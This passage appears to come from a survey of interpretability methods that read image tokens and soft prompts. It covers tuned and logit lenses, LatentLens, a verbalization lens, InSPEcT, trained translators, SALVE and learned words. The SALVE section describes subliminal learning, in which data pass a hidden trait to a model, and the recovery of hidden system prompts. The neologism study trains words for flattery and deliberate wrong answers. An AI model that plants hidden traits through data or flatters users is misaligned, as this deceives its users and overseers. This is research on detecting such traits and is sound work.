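$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the missing updates with a learned constant, and the matrix $A_\ell$ maps the directions used at layer ℓ to those used at the last layer. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution at the same position. It needs no human labels and doesn't change the model's weights.

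On ordinary text, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next word better. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the hidden-state directions that most influenced the tuned lens tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output. This is some evidence that the lens picks up features the model uses.

The corrections add many parameters to train in large models. At a width of 4,096, one matrix $A_\ell$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, and every layer needs its own matrix. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, report that earlier trained lenses had been applied only to models with at most 20 billion parameters. They replace each matrix with a compressed version, which cuts the number of trained parameters by up to 98.4 per cent.

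A tuned lens still aims at the next word. A *linear probe* can aim at any property for which labelled examples exist. It is a classifier of the form

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Vh + c)$$

where y is the label, such as a word's part of speech, and training fits V and c to pairs of hidden states and correct labels. The probe assumes that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers is enough to recover the property. In an online chapter on lens methods, Bau Lab raises two objections. Someone has to choose the set of labels in advance, and the result may not reflect how the model does its original task. If a probe recovers the speaker's sex from a speech token, the information is there, but the model may never use it.

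The need for labels also limits where probes are useful. Speech comes with transcripts and images can come with object names, but the individual vectors in a soft prompt or a stretch of latent reasoning have no labels.

The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026 and analysed in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), identifies how small changes to a hidden state would change the model's words. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend lenses from single vocabulary items to longer phrases. Their method uses the words from an existing lens as clues to search for candidate phrases. The model then derives a vector for each candidate, and the method scores these vectors against the original hidden state. They tested it on 2,400 multi-step fill-in-the-blank questions, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The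 correct concept was among the top ten candidates in 36.6 per cent of cases with clues from the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent with clues from another lens, compared with 21.7 per cent for an earlier method.

### How LatentLens works

Krojer and colleagues argue that the natural comparison for a hidden state is another hidden state. Their method has a preparation stage, done once for each language model, and a search stage:

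1. Run every sentence in a large corpus through the language model. At selected layers, store the hidden state of each token together with the sentence it came from.
2. Run the model on the image and take the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell')}$ at the position and layer of interest.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector, including those from other layers.
4. Return the sentences belonging to the k most similar vectors, with the matching word marked.

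In symbols, the method looks for the largest values of

$$\cos\big(h_i^{(\ell')}, \, r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

over all sentences j, token positions t and stored layers ℓ. The layers ℓ and ℓ′ can differ.

Suppose the toy model had also stored the hidden state (2, 1, 1) for the last word of "a brown couch" and (0, 2, 1) for the last word of "a baked potato". Their cosine similarities with h = (2, 1, 2) are 0.95 and 0.60, so LatentLens would return "a brown **couch**".

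The corpus contains 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of images in which people described individual regions with phrases such as "the door of a pickup truck". The researchers stored hidden states from eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To save memory, they kept at most 20 contexts for each vocabulary item at each layer. Preparing the index took about 13 hours, including two hours to run the descriptions through the model. The index occupies about 26 gigabytes, and searching it takes 29 milliseconds per image.

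The context gives more detail than a single word. For one image token of a church tower, the best match was the last word of "stone tower with gold **clocks**". In a manual check of 50 readings, the preceding words improved the description in 64 per cent of cases, made no difference in 28 per cent and misled in 8 per cent. Words after the match had no influence on the stored vector, because these language models only attend to earlier positions.

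### Image tokens in 15 models

Krojer and colleagues tested the method on nine models they had built and six from other developers. They built the nine by combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone.

For each model, they sampled 100 image patches and read the corresponding tokens at several layers (nine in the models they had built). GPT-5 received the picture, with a red box around the region, and the five best words from one of the methods. It judged whether any of the words related to the picture, and could accept a word as concrete (visible in the region), abstract (a related idea) or global (visible elsewhere in the picture). A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of its five words.

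Averaged over all models and layers, 68 per cent of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32 per cent with embedding lookup and 24 per cent with the logit lens.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the layer and the model. The logit lens stayed below 25 per cent in the lower layers of all nine purpose-built models, but reached 60 to 80 per cent at layers 24 and 30 of those based on OLMo. Embedding lookup scored 34 to 62 per cent on OLMo from the input onwards, but less than 20 per cent on Qwen2. LatentLens stayed between 60 and 85 per cent at every layer for nearly all the purpose-built models.

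The tuned lens didn't help. Krojer and colleagues trained one for each of four models, using about 1.15 million image tokens per model. They chose the three models on which the logit lens scored lowest and the one on which it scored highest.

| Model | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) | LatentLens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
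| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

A likely reason is that the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction at each position. But these vision-language models learn only from their predictions of caption words, so nothing in their training rewards a meaningful prediction at an image position. A more accurate copy of that prediction needn't describe the image any better.

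Results on the six released models were more mixed. LatentLens made 86 per cent of tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 78 per cent in Molmo-72B, but only 55 to 62 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figure fell to 33 to 35 per cent in the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which was still better on average than the other two lenses. Size alone can't explain the low figures, since Molmo-72B is the largest of the six. Krojer and colleagues do not identify the cause.

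### How far to trust the 68 per cent

The researchers checked the judge, GPT-5, against human annotations of 1,020 readings, with an average of 1.8 annotators per reading. It agreed with the human majority in 84.4 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. By convention, 0.68 is substantial. But the annotators were the researchers themselves, and they used the same generous definition as the judge, so the agreement shows that GPT-5 applies the definition much as they do, but not whether the definition is too loose.

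The comparison also gives LatentLens two advantages. Its candidates come from descriptions of pictures, so even a poor match is usually a word like "building" or "white". The other methods search the whole vocabulary and often return pieces of computer code. The judge was also given whole words from LatentLens but raw vocabulary items, including fragments, from the other methods.

Krojer and colleagues retrained the projection for OLMo with CLIP and saved it at intermediate steps. After 100 steps, when the projection had learned almost nothing, the judge still accepted 12 per cent of the LatentLens readings, compared with 71 per cent by the end of training. This is a rough comparison, but loose judging and picture-related words seem to explain only a small part of the score.

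They also trained a version that only had to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was. The share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 points, from 72 per cent to about 38, and none of the nearest words matched those of the captioning model. The judge still accepted generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". "Upper" may be a correct reading of a vector trained to encode position, but "background" and "outside" would fit many patches. The drop suggests that image tokens become readable as descriptions because the model learns to describe pictures. A soft prompt or latent reasoning token trained on a narrow task might be much less readable.

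Other changes to the training set-up mattered less. Using a simple linear projection lowered the share by 0.2 points, training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5, and letting the language model's weights change raised it by 5.5. A different random seed barely changed the share, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest tokens stayed the same. The replacements were usually similar concepts, so a single retrieved word is best taken as an indication of the general topic.

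The size of the corpus had surprisingly little effect. Krojer and colleagues removed stored vectors at random and averaged the results over three models and four layers:

| Share of stored vectors kept | Interpretable tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4 |
| 1% | 67.3 |
| 10% | 72.5 |
| 100% | 71.6 |

With 1 per cent of the vectors, the index shrinks to about 250 megabytes. The descriptions become less precise because there are fewer contexts to match, but most tokens still get a related word.

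The content of the corpus probably matters more than its size. Krojer and colleagues warn that it may cover specialised scientific images and non-Western settings poorly. Nouns make up 45 to 50 per cent of the matches, which may partly reflect how people describe regions of a picture. In a small test on 20 tokens, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the words before the match over six rounds, keeping the phrases most similar to the image token. This found a closer phrase for 17 of the 20. For example, "A white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" became "grand arched beige building", which raised the similarity from 0.415 to 0.463. For seven tokens, the best match changed to a different word, so the top label can depend on which 20 contexts the index contains.

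This dependence would be a serious problem for other kinds of non-text tokens. For example, if a token encoded an instruction to check each step of a calculation, an index of picture descriptions would have no good match, but the search would still return the nearest phrase. Krojer and colleagues have since released a more general collection of stored vectors.

### The mid-layer leap

Since LatentLens searches several layers at once, it also shows which layer of text processing an image token most resembles. In OLMo with SigLIP, image tokens at the input had most of their nearest neighbours at layer 8, although one would expect them to resemble text near the input. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the nearest neighbours came from layer 16 regardless of which layer the image token was taken from. Krojer and colleagues call this the *mid-layer leap*. All six released models also showed it, although in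 Qwen2-VL-7B the leap was only to layer 4.

Embedding lookup undercounts the readable tokens partly because image tokens enter the model in a form closer to words the model has already processed in context than to the rows of the embedding matrix.

Krojer and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder and the projection already do for image tokens what the language model's first layers do for text. As evidence, they compared each token's hidden states with its own input vector. For text, the cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For image tokens in the nine models, it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, so the language model changed them little.

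Image tokens may change little between layers partly because their vectors are so long, often 10 to 100 times as long as those of text tokens. An update of ordinary size barely changes the direction of such a long vector, so the direction could stay almost the same even if the token needed more processing. The small change is therefore weaker evidence that image tokens arrive fully processed. The leap itself isn't affected, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

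### Reading early layers through the output matrix

The logit lens gives poor results in early layers, but *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the unembedding matrix can still work as a reference there after a suitable transformation.

Feucht and colleagues started with a task that has a known answer, reading a word printed on a photograph. A transformer's attention mechanism consists of many heads, each of which copies certain information from one position to another. The team ranked the heads by how strongly their output favoured the printed word. When they replaced the output of the top 10 per cent with an average value, the models could no longer read the word. Doing the same to random heads in late layers did less damage.

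These heads turned out to be useful for more than printed text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a picture of a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". They then combined the heads' weights into a single matrix and placed it before the logit lens:

$$L_p = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{O}_p} W_O^{(l,h)} W_V^{(l,h)}, \qquad \text{VerbalLens}(a) = \text{LogitLens}(L_p \, a)$$

$\mathcal{O}_p$ is the set of selected heads, each identified by its layer l and its number h within that layer. $W_V$ selects what a head takes from a position, and $W_O$ converts it into an update at the receiving position. Applying $L_p$ to a hidden state a gives the combined output the heads would produce if they all attended only to a.

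This "verbalization lens" gave meaningful words from layer 0, before the language model had done any processing. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, it almost perfectly separated pictures that contained an object from those that didn't, across layers. Locating the object was harder. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the plain logit lens's 0.161. The researchers think some image tokens may store information about the whole picture, which would make words appear in the wrong place.

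With the same kind of judge that Krojer and colleagues used, the new verbalization lens scored about the same as LatentLens on three of four models and 40.5 points higher on the fourth, LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Many tokens that LatentLens failed to interpret in that model therefore contained information that could be described. A low LatentLens score can result from a failure of the method, which is a reason for caution about any future negative result on soft prompts or latent reasoning.

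The verbalization lens may be harder to apply to soft prompts and latent reasoning tokens, because they don't each have one correct word. Feucht and colleagues relied on having one for each training picture to find the right heads.

### Readable content and the model's behaviour

The LatentLens results don't show that a model uses what the lens reads. A peer reviewer asked how the researchers knew that the top five matches influenced the model and weren't a side effect. In a reply published with the paper, the researchers wrote, "The short answer is: we don't." They had tried setting either readable or unreadable tokens to zero and measuring the effect on captions, but some models behaved strangely, and they considered the results too preliminary to report.

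Across the nine models, the researchers found no correlation between the share of interpretable tokens and the quality of the captions. For example, Llama 3 with DINOv2 had a higher share of interpretable tokens than Llama 3 with SigLIP (77.4 per cent against 62.3), but GPT-4o rated its captions much lower (4.5 out of 10 against 7.0). A token can evidently be easy to label without helping the model to describe the picture well. The label may leave out details that a caption needs, or the model may not use the information.

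Feucht and colleagues also edited the image tokens' vectors in Qwen3-VL models, subtracting one concept and adding another using only the directions that the selected heads read. After one edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". This shows that information in those directions can affect the model's output. It doesn't validate LatentLens's labels, because LatentLens compares whole vectors, including directions those heads may not read.

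Krojer and colleagues proposed using LatentLens on soft prompts, latent reasoning and speech. Sternberg and colleagues have applied the approach to speech, using one averaged text vector per word instead of individual sentences. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have applied LatentLens to soft prompts or latent reasoning tokens, although its developers say they are working on latent reasoning. The nearest equivalent is in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which compares latent reasoning tokens with the hidden states at the end of each written reasoning step. Like LatentLens, it uses hidden states from real text as reference vectors, but it measures how well the two sets correspond overall and doesn't search for a label for each token.

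## Can a soft prompt be put into words?

Embedding lookup and the lenses label one vector at a time, but explaining what a soft prompt does usually takes a sentence, such as "It sorts news stories into four sections." Several research groups have therefore had a language model, usually the one the prompt steers, write this sentence from the vectors themselves. A description generated this way is a *verbalisation*.

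A model could plausibly describe a soft prompt in words, because it already responds to the prompt and so must extract something from it. But the description may be a guess, since language models write fluent task descriptions even when they have no information about the task. "Decide whether the text is positive or negative" would be a fair guess for almost any classification prompt.

### InSPEcT

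Patchscopes, a framework that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses patching to make a model explain its own hidden states. The text of the receiving run leads the model to put the copied hidden state into words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, adapt this to soft prompts and call their version InSPEcT. For a soft prompt of n vectors, it works as follows:

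1. Run the model on the soft prompt and store the n hidden states $p_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, p_n^{(\ell)}$ at a source layer ℓ.
2. Write a second prompt in ordinary text. It lists a few example tasks, each with a short description and its class labels, and ends with n placeholder tokens, all of them the letter x.
3. Run the model on the second prompt. At a target layer ℓ*, overwrite the hidden state of each placeholder with the stored one, so that $x_i^{(\ell^*)} \leftarrow p_i^{(\ell)}$.
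4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the soft prompt as a kind of task description, it should continue in the format of the examples, with a sentence and a list of labels. The description it generates can be longer or shorter than the soft prompt and can draw on all n vectors together.

Ramati and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on four tasks: two-class sentiment in film reviews, five-class sentiment in film reviews, news topics, and subjective versus objective sentences. They left out a fifth task, TREC, because the prompts for it were neither accurate nor readable. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts, three at each length of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies during training. The example tasks came from a set of eight that did not include the tested ones, and the team read every soft prompt with three different selections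 of examples.

They scored the descriptions in two ways. *Class Rate* is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description, so a description of a two-class sentiment task that mentions only "positive" scores 0.5. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share, from 0 to 1. They compared each description with eight to ten correct ones, ignoring words like "the", and kept the highest score.

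The best descriptions reached a Class Rate of 1.0 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. One news prompt produced "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics", which has all four correct labels and one extra. Class Rate doesn't penalise the extra label.

Both scores rose with the accuracy of the soft prompt, which is better evidence that the model reads the prompt than the high scores themselves. The text around the placeholders stays the same during training, so a model that merely guessed a common task should guess it equally often for a bad prompt and a good one. Longer prompts were also more readable. Ramati and colleagues suggest this is because each vector in a long prompt has to hold fewer features of the task.

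**Shortcuts learned from SNLI.** SNLI is a standard data set in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Certain words tend to appear with certain answers, so a model can score well without comparing the sentences. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors each on SNLI and saved each one over eight epochs (passes through the data). They then replaced the list of example tasks with a request for a short sentence on the features used to classify each label.

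They counted how often the output contained words that an earlier study had linked most strongly to one answer, and compared the counts with those for untrained prompts. These words became more frequent from the start of training. For comparison, they also tracked the most common words in the outputs and a random selection of words, and both groups became slightly less frequent.

The researchers then checked how the prompts behaved. For example, the word "outside" goes with entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. If 65 per cent of the examples containing "outside" are really entailments and the model predicts 70 per cent, the bias is 5 points. The bias was generally positive when the description contained such words and centred on zero when it did not. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was about 3 in 100 billion, according to a sign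 test.

This result concerns how a prompt does its task, which would be hard to guess from the task's name. It is a correlation, though, and training time could explain part of it, since the words and the bias may both increase as training goes on. Ramati and colleagues did not test whether editing a description and making the corresponding change to the soft prompt altered the prompt's behaviour. They list such causal tests as future work.

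### Which layers to patch

InSPEcT needs no training, but the user has to choose a source layer and a target layer. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most pairs produce nonsense and that neither the InSPEcT paper nor its code recommends one. So for Llama 3.1 8B they tried all 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, which took about 25 minutes per data set on one data-centre graphics processor, an A100.

The search picks the pair whose output best matches the correct labels, so it requires the answer that the method is supposed to find. This is a more basic problem than the amount of compute the search uses. Someone reading an unfamiliar soft prompt can only use a pair that worked on other prompts.

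Kongsomjit and colleagues tried InSPEcT on their own classification tasks. A full search over pairs of source and target layers would have taken about 95 days, so they used 50 of the data sets to choose a pair. The best pair was source layer 27 and target layer 0, but InSPEcT's average recall (the same measure as Class Rate) with that pair was zero on the test sets. For a soft prompt that sorted sentences into drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, the output was a question about whether Shakespeare or Marlowe had written a text.

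The method did much better on the five tasks from the original study. The results below compare it with the team's own trained translator. F1 combines recall with precision, so it also penalises irrelevant words.

| Task | InSPEcT recall | InSPEcT F1 | Translator recall | Translator F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
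| Subj (subjective or objective) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 1.0 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| TREC (type of answer) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The contrast between these tasks and the musical instruments has at least two possible explanations. One layer pair may not suit thousands of different prompts, or InSPEcT may depend on the model recognising a familiar task from a weak signal, which is easier for sentiment than for a made-up set of labels.

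### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues replaced the search with supervised learning. Their translator starts as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the soft prompts steer. It receives the 20 vectors of a soft prompt and learns to write the matching task description. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

No collection of soft prompts with correct descriptions existed, so the team built two and trained a separate translator on each. Each training pair needs its own soft prompt, and each soft prompt needs its own data set.

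**The classification translator.** The first collection has 5,500 generated data sets. For each one, the researchers drew random words from an English corpus as inspiration and had a language model generate five related labels and 100 sentences per label. The translator's target is the list of labels, such as "nurse, physician, surgeon, pharmacist, radiologist".

The translator had an average recall of 0.80, or four labels out of five, and an F1 of 0.68 on the tenth of the collection held back for testing. For the instruments prompt, it wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo", which includes all the correct labels and three extra ones.

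**The general translator.** The second collection comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a set of 1,616 language tasks with written instructions. Filtering left 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing. The translator overfitted with so few examples, so the team added ten paraphrases of each instruction.

To test these descriptions, Kongsomjit and colleagues gave each one to the untrained Llama model as an ordinary prompt and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. The descriptions scored 0.22 and the soft prompts themselves about 0.7, hence the claim that the descriptions retain 32 per cent of the performance. InSPEcT's descriptions retained 13 per cent. About 84 per cent of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47 per cent of InSPEcT's.

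For the 32 per cent result, the team sampled ten descriptions per soft prompt and kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples. Without this selection, the translator scored 0.18, or about a quarter of the soft prompts' performance. But the original human instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. Even a perfect reading would therefore have scored poorly by this measure, because a plain instruction helps the model less than a trained prompt does.

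### Does the translator read the prompt or guess the task?

To achieve these classification results, the translator must get at least the theme from the vectors. The label sets cover thousands of themes, so no fixed guess would name four of the five labels on average.

The translator may not need to detect every label, because the five labels in each set are closely related. If it detects "piano" and "flute", it can add "violin" from general knowledge. One medical prompt had the labels analgesic, antifungal, antibiotic, antiviral and antipyretic. The translator named the first four and then wrote "antiseptic", a related word that wasn't one of the labels. An earlier translator, trained on sets of unrelated labels, did worse on the five tasks from the InSPEcT study. Kongsomjit and colleagues think tightly related labels are closer to real tasks, but such labels also make it easier to guess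 the missing ones.

The general translator often gets a prompt's labels right, but the surrounding detail seems to come from the kinds of instructions it saw in training. It had never seen a prompt for the subjective/objective task, and it named both labels correctly but described the input as Amazon reviews of food. Given a prompt for judging whether one sentence could be the cause of another, it found the labels "plausible" and "not plausible" but invented a story about plot holes. For five-class film reviews, it got everything wrong and described sorting messages into invitations and retweets.

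Labels may be easy to recover because a soft prompt has to make the model produce exactly those words. This could also explain a result that conflicts with InSPEcT's. One prompt for sorting sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was only 41 per cent accurate, yet the translator listed all five labels and nothing else. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt contains the right instruction but the small model fails to carry it out. It could equally contain the list of permitted answers and very little about how to choose among them.

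The researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training prompts with the same five labels but different sorting rules, then checking whether the descriptions change. The current translator would probably fail this test because it is trained to output a task's official description, regardless of what the soft prompt learned. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns to describe what the task is, and that nothing in its training covers how a prompt solves it. If a prompt for ranking job applications discriminates against a minority, the translator would probably output only that the prompt ranks job applications.

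### Asking the model to repeat its system prompt

A simpler approach is to put the soft prompt where instructions normally go and ask the model what its instructions are. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses this approach, in a method called SALVE, to find traits hidden in training data.

In the main experiment, a "teacher" model is told to love cats in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It then continues sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers can pick up the preference for cats, although the data contain no references to animals. This effect is called *subliminal learning*.

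Hu and colleagues show that such data identify the hidden system prompt in principle. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's prompt and s any candidate. With unlimited data, the average prediction error of the original model under s is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = C + \mathbb{E}_x \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

where x is a request to continue some numbers and C does not depend on s. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities under the two prompts differ. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so no prompt beats the true one. Under mild assumptions no other prompt equals it either.

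The formula doesn't say how to find $s^*$ among all possible texts. SALVE takes a route through a soft prompt:

1. Train 128 vectors, in the position of the system prompt, to predict the teacher's numbers.
2. Ask the same model to reply with its system prompt and nothing else. Sample 16 possible first sentences for each of four parallel drafts.
3. Put each draft in place of the soft prompt and measure its prediction error on 256 training examples.
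4. Keep the four best drafts, extend each by another sentence, and repeat for 12 rounds.
5. Return the draft with the lowest error from any round.

Without the search, the model often falls back on "You are a helpful assistant" or repeats the request.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times for each of four animals on Qwen2.5-7B. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. One began "You are a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats." When given the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the target animal in 88 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal, compared with 98 per cent when given the teacher's prompt. The prediction error was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the teacher's prompt.

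The search probably needs the soft prompt to find the animal, even though it also scores drafts on the training data. GPT-5.4-mini, given examples of the data and the scores of its earlier attempts, never named the animal in 20 runs. Neither did any of six methods, counting variants, that use gradients to search for the text directly. LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words but lacks the sentence-by-sentence search, named the animal in 7 of 20 runs. Sampling many complete answers and keeping the best one worked as well as SALVE, with both naming the animal in 18 of 20 runs, so the soft prompt and the scoring mattered more in this experiment than the search method.

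SALVE did less well when the teacher's preference came from a vector added to its hidden states instead of a system prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected another that predicted the data with lower error.

The recovered texts can also contain invented details. In a further experiment, the researchers used data selected to make a model flatter its users. One recovered prompt correctly included a promise to give only compliments, but it also included a claim that its author was very judgemental about carbs. A reader who didn't know what the data was selected to do could not tell which part to believe. Hu and colleagues write that models' ability to verbalise soft prompts is not well understood.

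### Prompts trained inside a sentence

SALVE trains its vectors in the same place where the model later has to describe them. Two other studies suggest that what surrounds a prompt during training strongly affects whether a model can describe it at all.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, an April 2026 post on a personal website, returns to the Gemma prompt that imitates "Be concise." and has "London" as its nearest word. The prompt's four vectors were placed before the user's message during training. When asked about them, the model gave one garbled answer that mentioned conciseness and other answers such as "Rewrite." A prompt for answering in Spanish changed the language of the descriptions to Spanish instead of being described.

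The post's remedy is to train the vectors inside short phrases, such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___.", switching phrases at random between training steps, so the vectors have to work like the missing word in all of them. The new conciseness prompt imitated the instruction slightly better than the old one, closing 99 per cent of the gap in output probabilities instead of 97. All four reported descriptions were right, and one was "Be concise." word for word. For the Spanish prompt, the model now wrote "Please respond in Spanish."

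The hidden states changed too. At layer 17, the written instruction "Be concise." activated 532 features of a sparse autoencoder. The original soft prompt activated 5 of these and the new one activated 36 (7 per cent), including features for brevity and summaries. The overlap is still small, so the new soft prompt and the written instruction work differently inside the model, even though the descriptions match.

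For the third target, the author made the model write brooding literary prose by shifting its hidden states instead of giving it a written instruction, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. Descriptions of the new prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard.", which fits the style, and an instruction to speak for "Iaeb Jagthos", a person who does not exist. The post is only a promising demonstration, because it covers three targets and one small model and includes no measurement of how well the descriptions work as prompts.

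**Learned words.** In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had earlier added new words to the vocabulary of the same Gemma model. A learned word is much like a one-vector soft prompt that always appears inside a sentence. Each training question ends by using the new word to request a kind of answer, and training changes only the word's embedding. The researchers trained one word for each of seven behaviours, using 700 questions with three sampled answers each.

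They then asked the model for synonyms and asked it twelve open questions about what such answers are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one long description. They also gave Gemini, for comparison, the model's replies to nearly the same questions without the new word.

To check the results, Hewitt and colleagues introduced *plug-in evaluation*, which puts the description in the place of the learned word and measures the behaviour again. The score is the share of the gap that the description closes:

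$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \text{base}}{\text{target} - \text{base}}$$

Here x is the measured behaviour, "base" is the model's normal behaviour and "target" is the behaviour in the training answers. For example, the model normally writes 42.9 sentences and the training answers for one word average 1.2. A description that brings the model down to 15.8 sentences scores 27.1 / 41.7, or 65 per cent.

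| Trained behaviour | Starting word | First two synonyms | Learned word (%) | Long description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive | 36 | 39 |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise | 105 | 110 |
| One sentence | accurate | statement, declaration | 98 | 98 |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone | 103 | 32 |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled | 103 | 100 |
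| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive | 95 | 76 |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny | 103 | 127 |

On average, the learned words scored 92 per cent and the long descriptions 83 per cent. The first synonyms scored only 25 per cent.

Several of the synonyms fit the starting word better than the trained behaviour. "Solitary" and "lone" match the starting word "single" but are unrelated to writing "like" more often, and "exact" and "precise" match "accurate". Each vector evidently kept part of its original meaning through training, much as class labels survived in the prompts of Lester and colleagues.

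The 15.8 sentences in the worked example came from a real case. In an early experiment with a word for one-sentence answers, the model offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened the model's answers and also those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms *machine-only synonyms* because they work on models but don't have that meaning for people. In Patel and colleagues' terms, "lack" is fairly faithful but not scrutable.

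The long description for wrong answers has a related weakness. It scores 127 per cent but is a poor account of what the word was trained to do. The training data contained deliberately incorrect answers, while the description calls for a random word or string of characters, a refusal, or spelling mistakes. It still scores well because a random string is also a wrong answer. A high plug-in score shows that a text has the right effect on the chosen measure, but other texts may have the same effect.

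### What the recipe contributes without the soft prompt

In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, researchers trained one to three vectors for object detection in specialised images. When asked directly about its soft prompt, the vision-language model usually described the blank space from which the vectors had started. The researchers therefore used an indirect method, Soft2Hard. With the soft prompt active, the model describes the objects to be detected in each training image, then condenses these descriptions into one instruction. The researchers test this instruction without the soft prompt, a control that most studies of this kind lack.

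Averaged over 20 data sets, the instruction reached a detection score of 12.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 10.8 for class names alone and 14.7 for the best soft prompts. The instruction achieved nearly half of the soft prompts' gain over class names, but nearly all of that improvement came from having the model look at the images and describe them, rather than from the soft prompt. The same recipe scored 12.2 with no soft prompt at any stage.

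The remaining 0.3 points are an average of gains on ten data sets and losses on the other ten. The largest gain was 4.1 points, on aerial images. All these figures come from single runs, and retraining the soft prompts with other random seeds changed their scores by 20 to 28 per cent, so the average difference could easily be noise. When the researchers moved both the words and the raw vectors to a newer model, the vectors did better on 18 of the 20 data sets.

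A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that a model can describe its soft prompt. The researchers trained ten vectors to make a 2-billion-parameter model add or multiply a list of numbers that came with no instruction. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. When the question also contained numbers, as in training, the model often named the operation correctly, with answers such as "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" It named multiplication for the multiplication prompts, so it wasn't just choosing the most common operation on two numbers.

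The descriptions were better for some prompts than others. The soft prompt for adding single digits solved 96 per cent of its problems, but the model most often described its task as continuing a sequence. The wording of the question also mattered, and some wordings led the model to do the sum instead of describing the task.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Training needed | Output | Test of correctness |
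|---|---|---|---|
| InSPEcT | None, but someone must find a suitable pair of layers | Task description with labels | Overlap with the true labels and description |
| Trained translator | Thousands of soft prompts with known labels, or hundreds with known instructions, for each base model | List of labels or an instruction | Overlap with the true description; performance as a prompt |
| SALVE | None beyond the soft prompt, but the search needs its training data | System prompt of several sentences | Naming of the hidden trait; behaviour and prediction error when used as a prompt |
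| Contextualised soft prompts | The soft prompt must be trained inside varied phrases | Short instruction | Comparison with the known instruction by eye |
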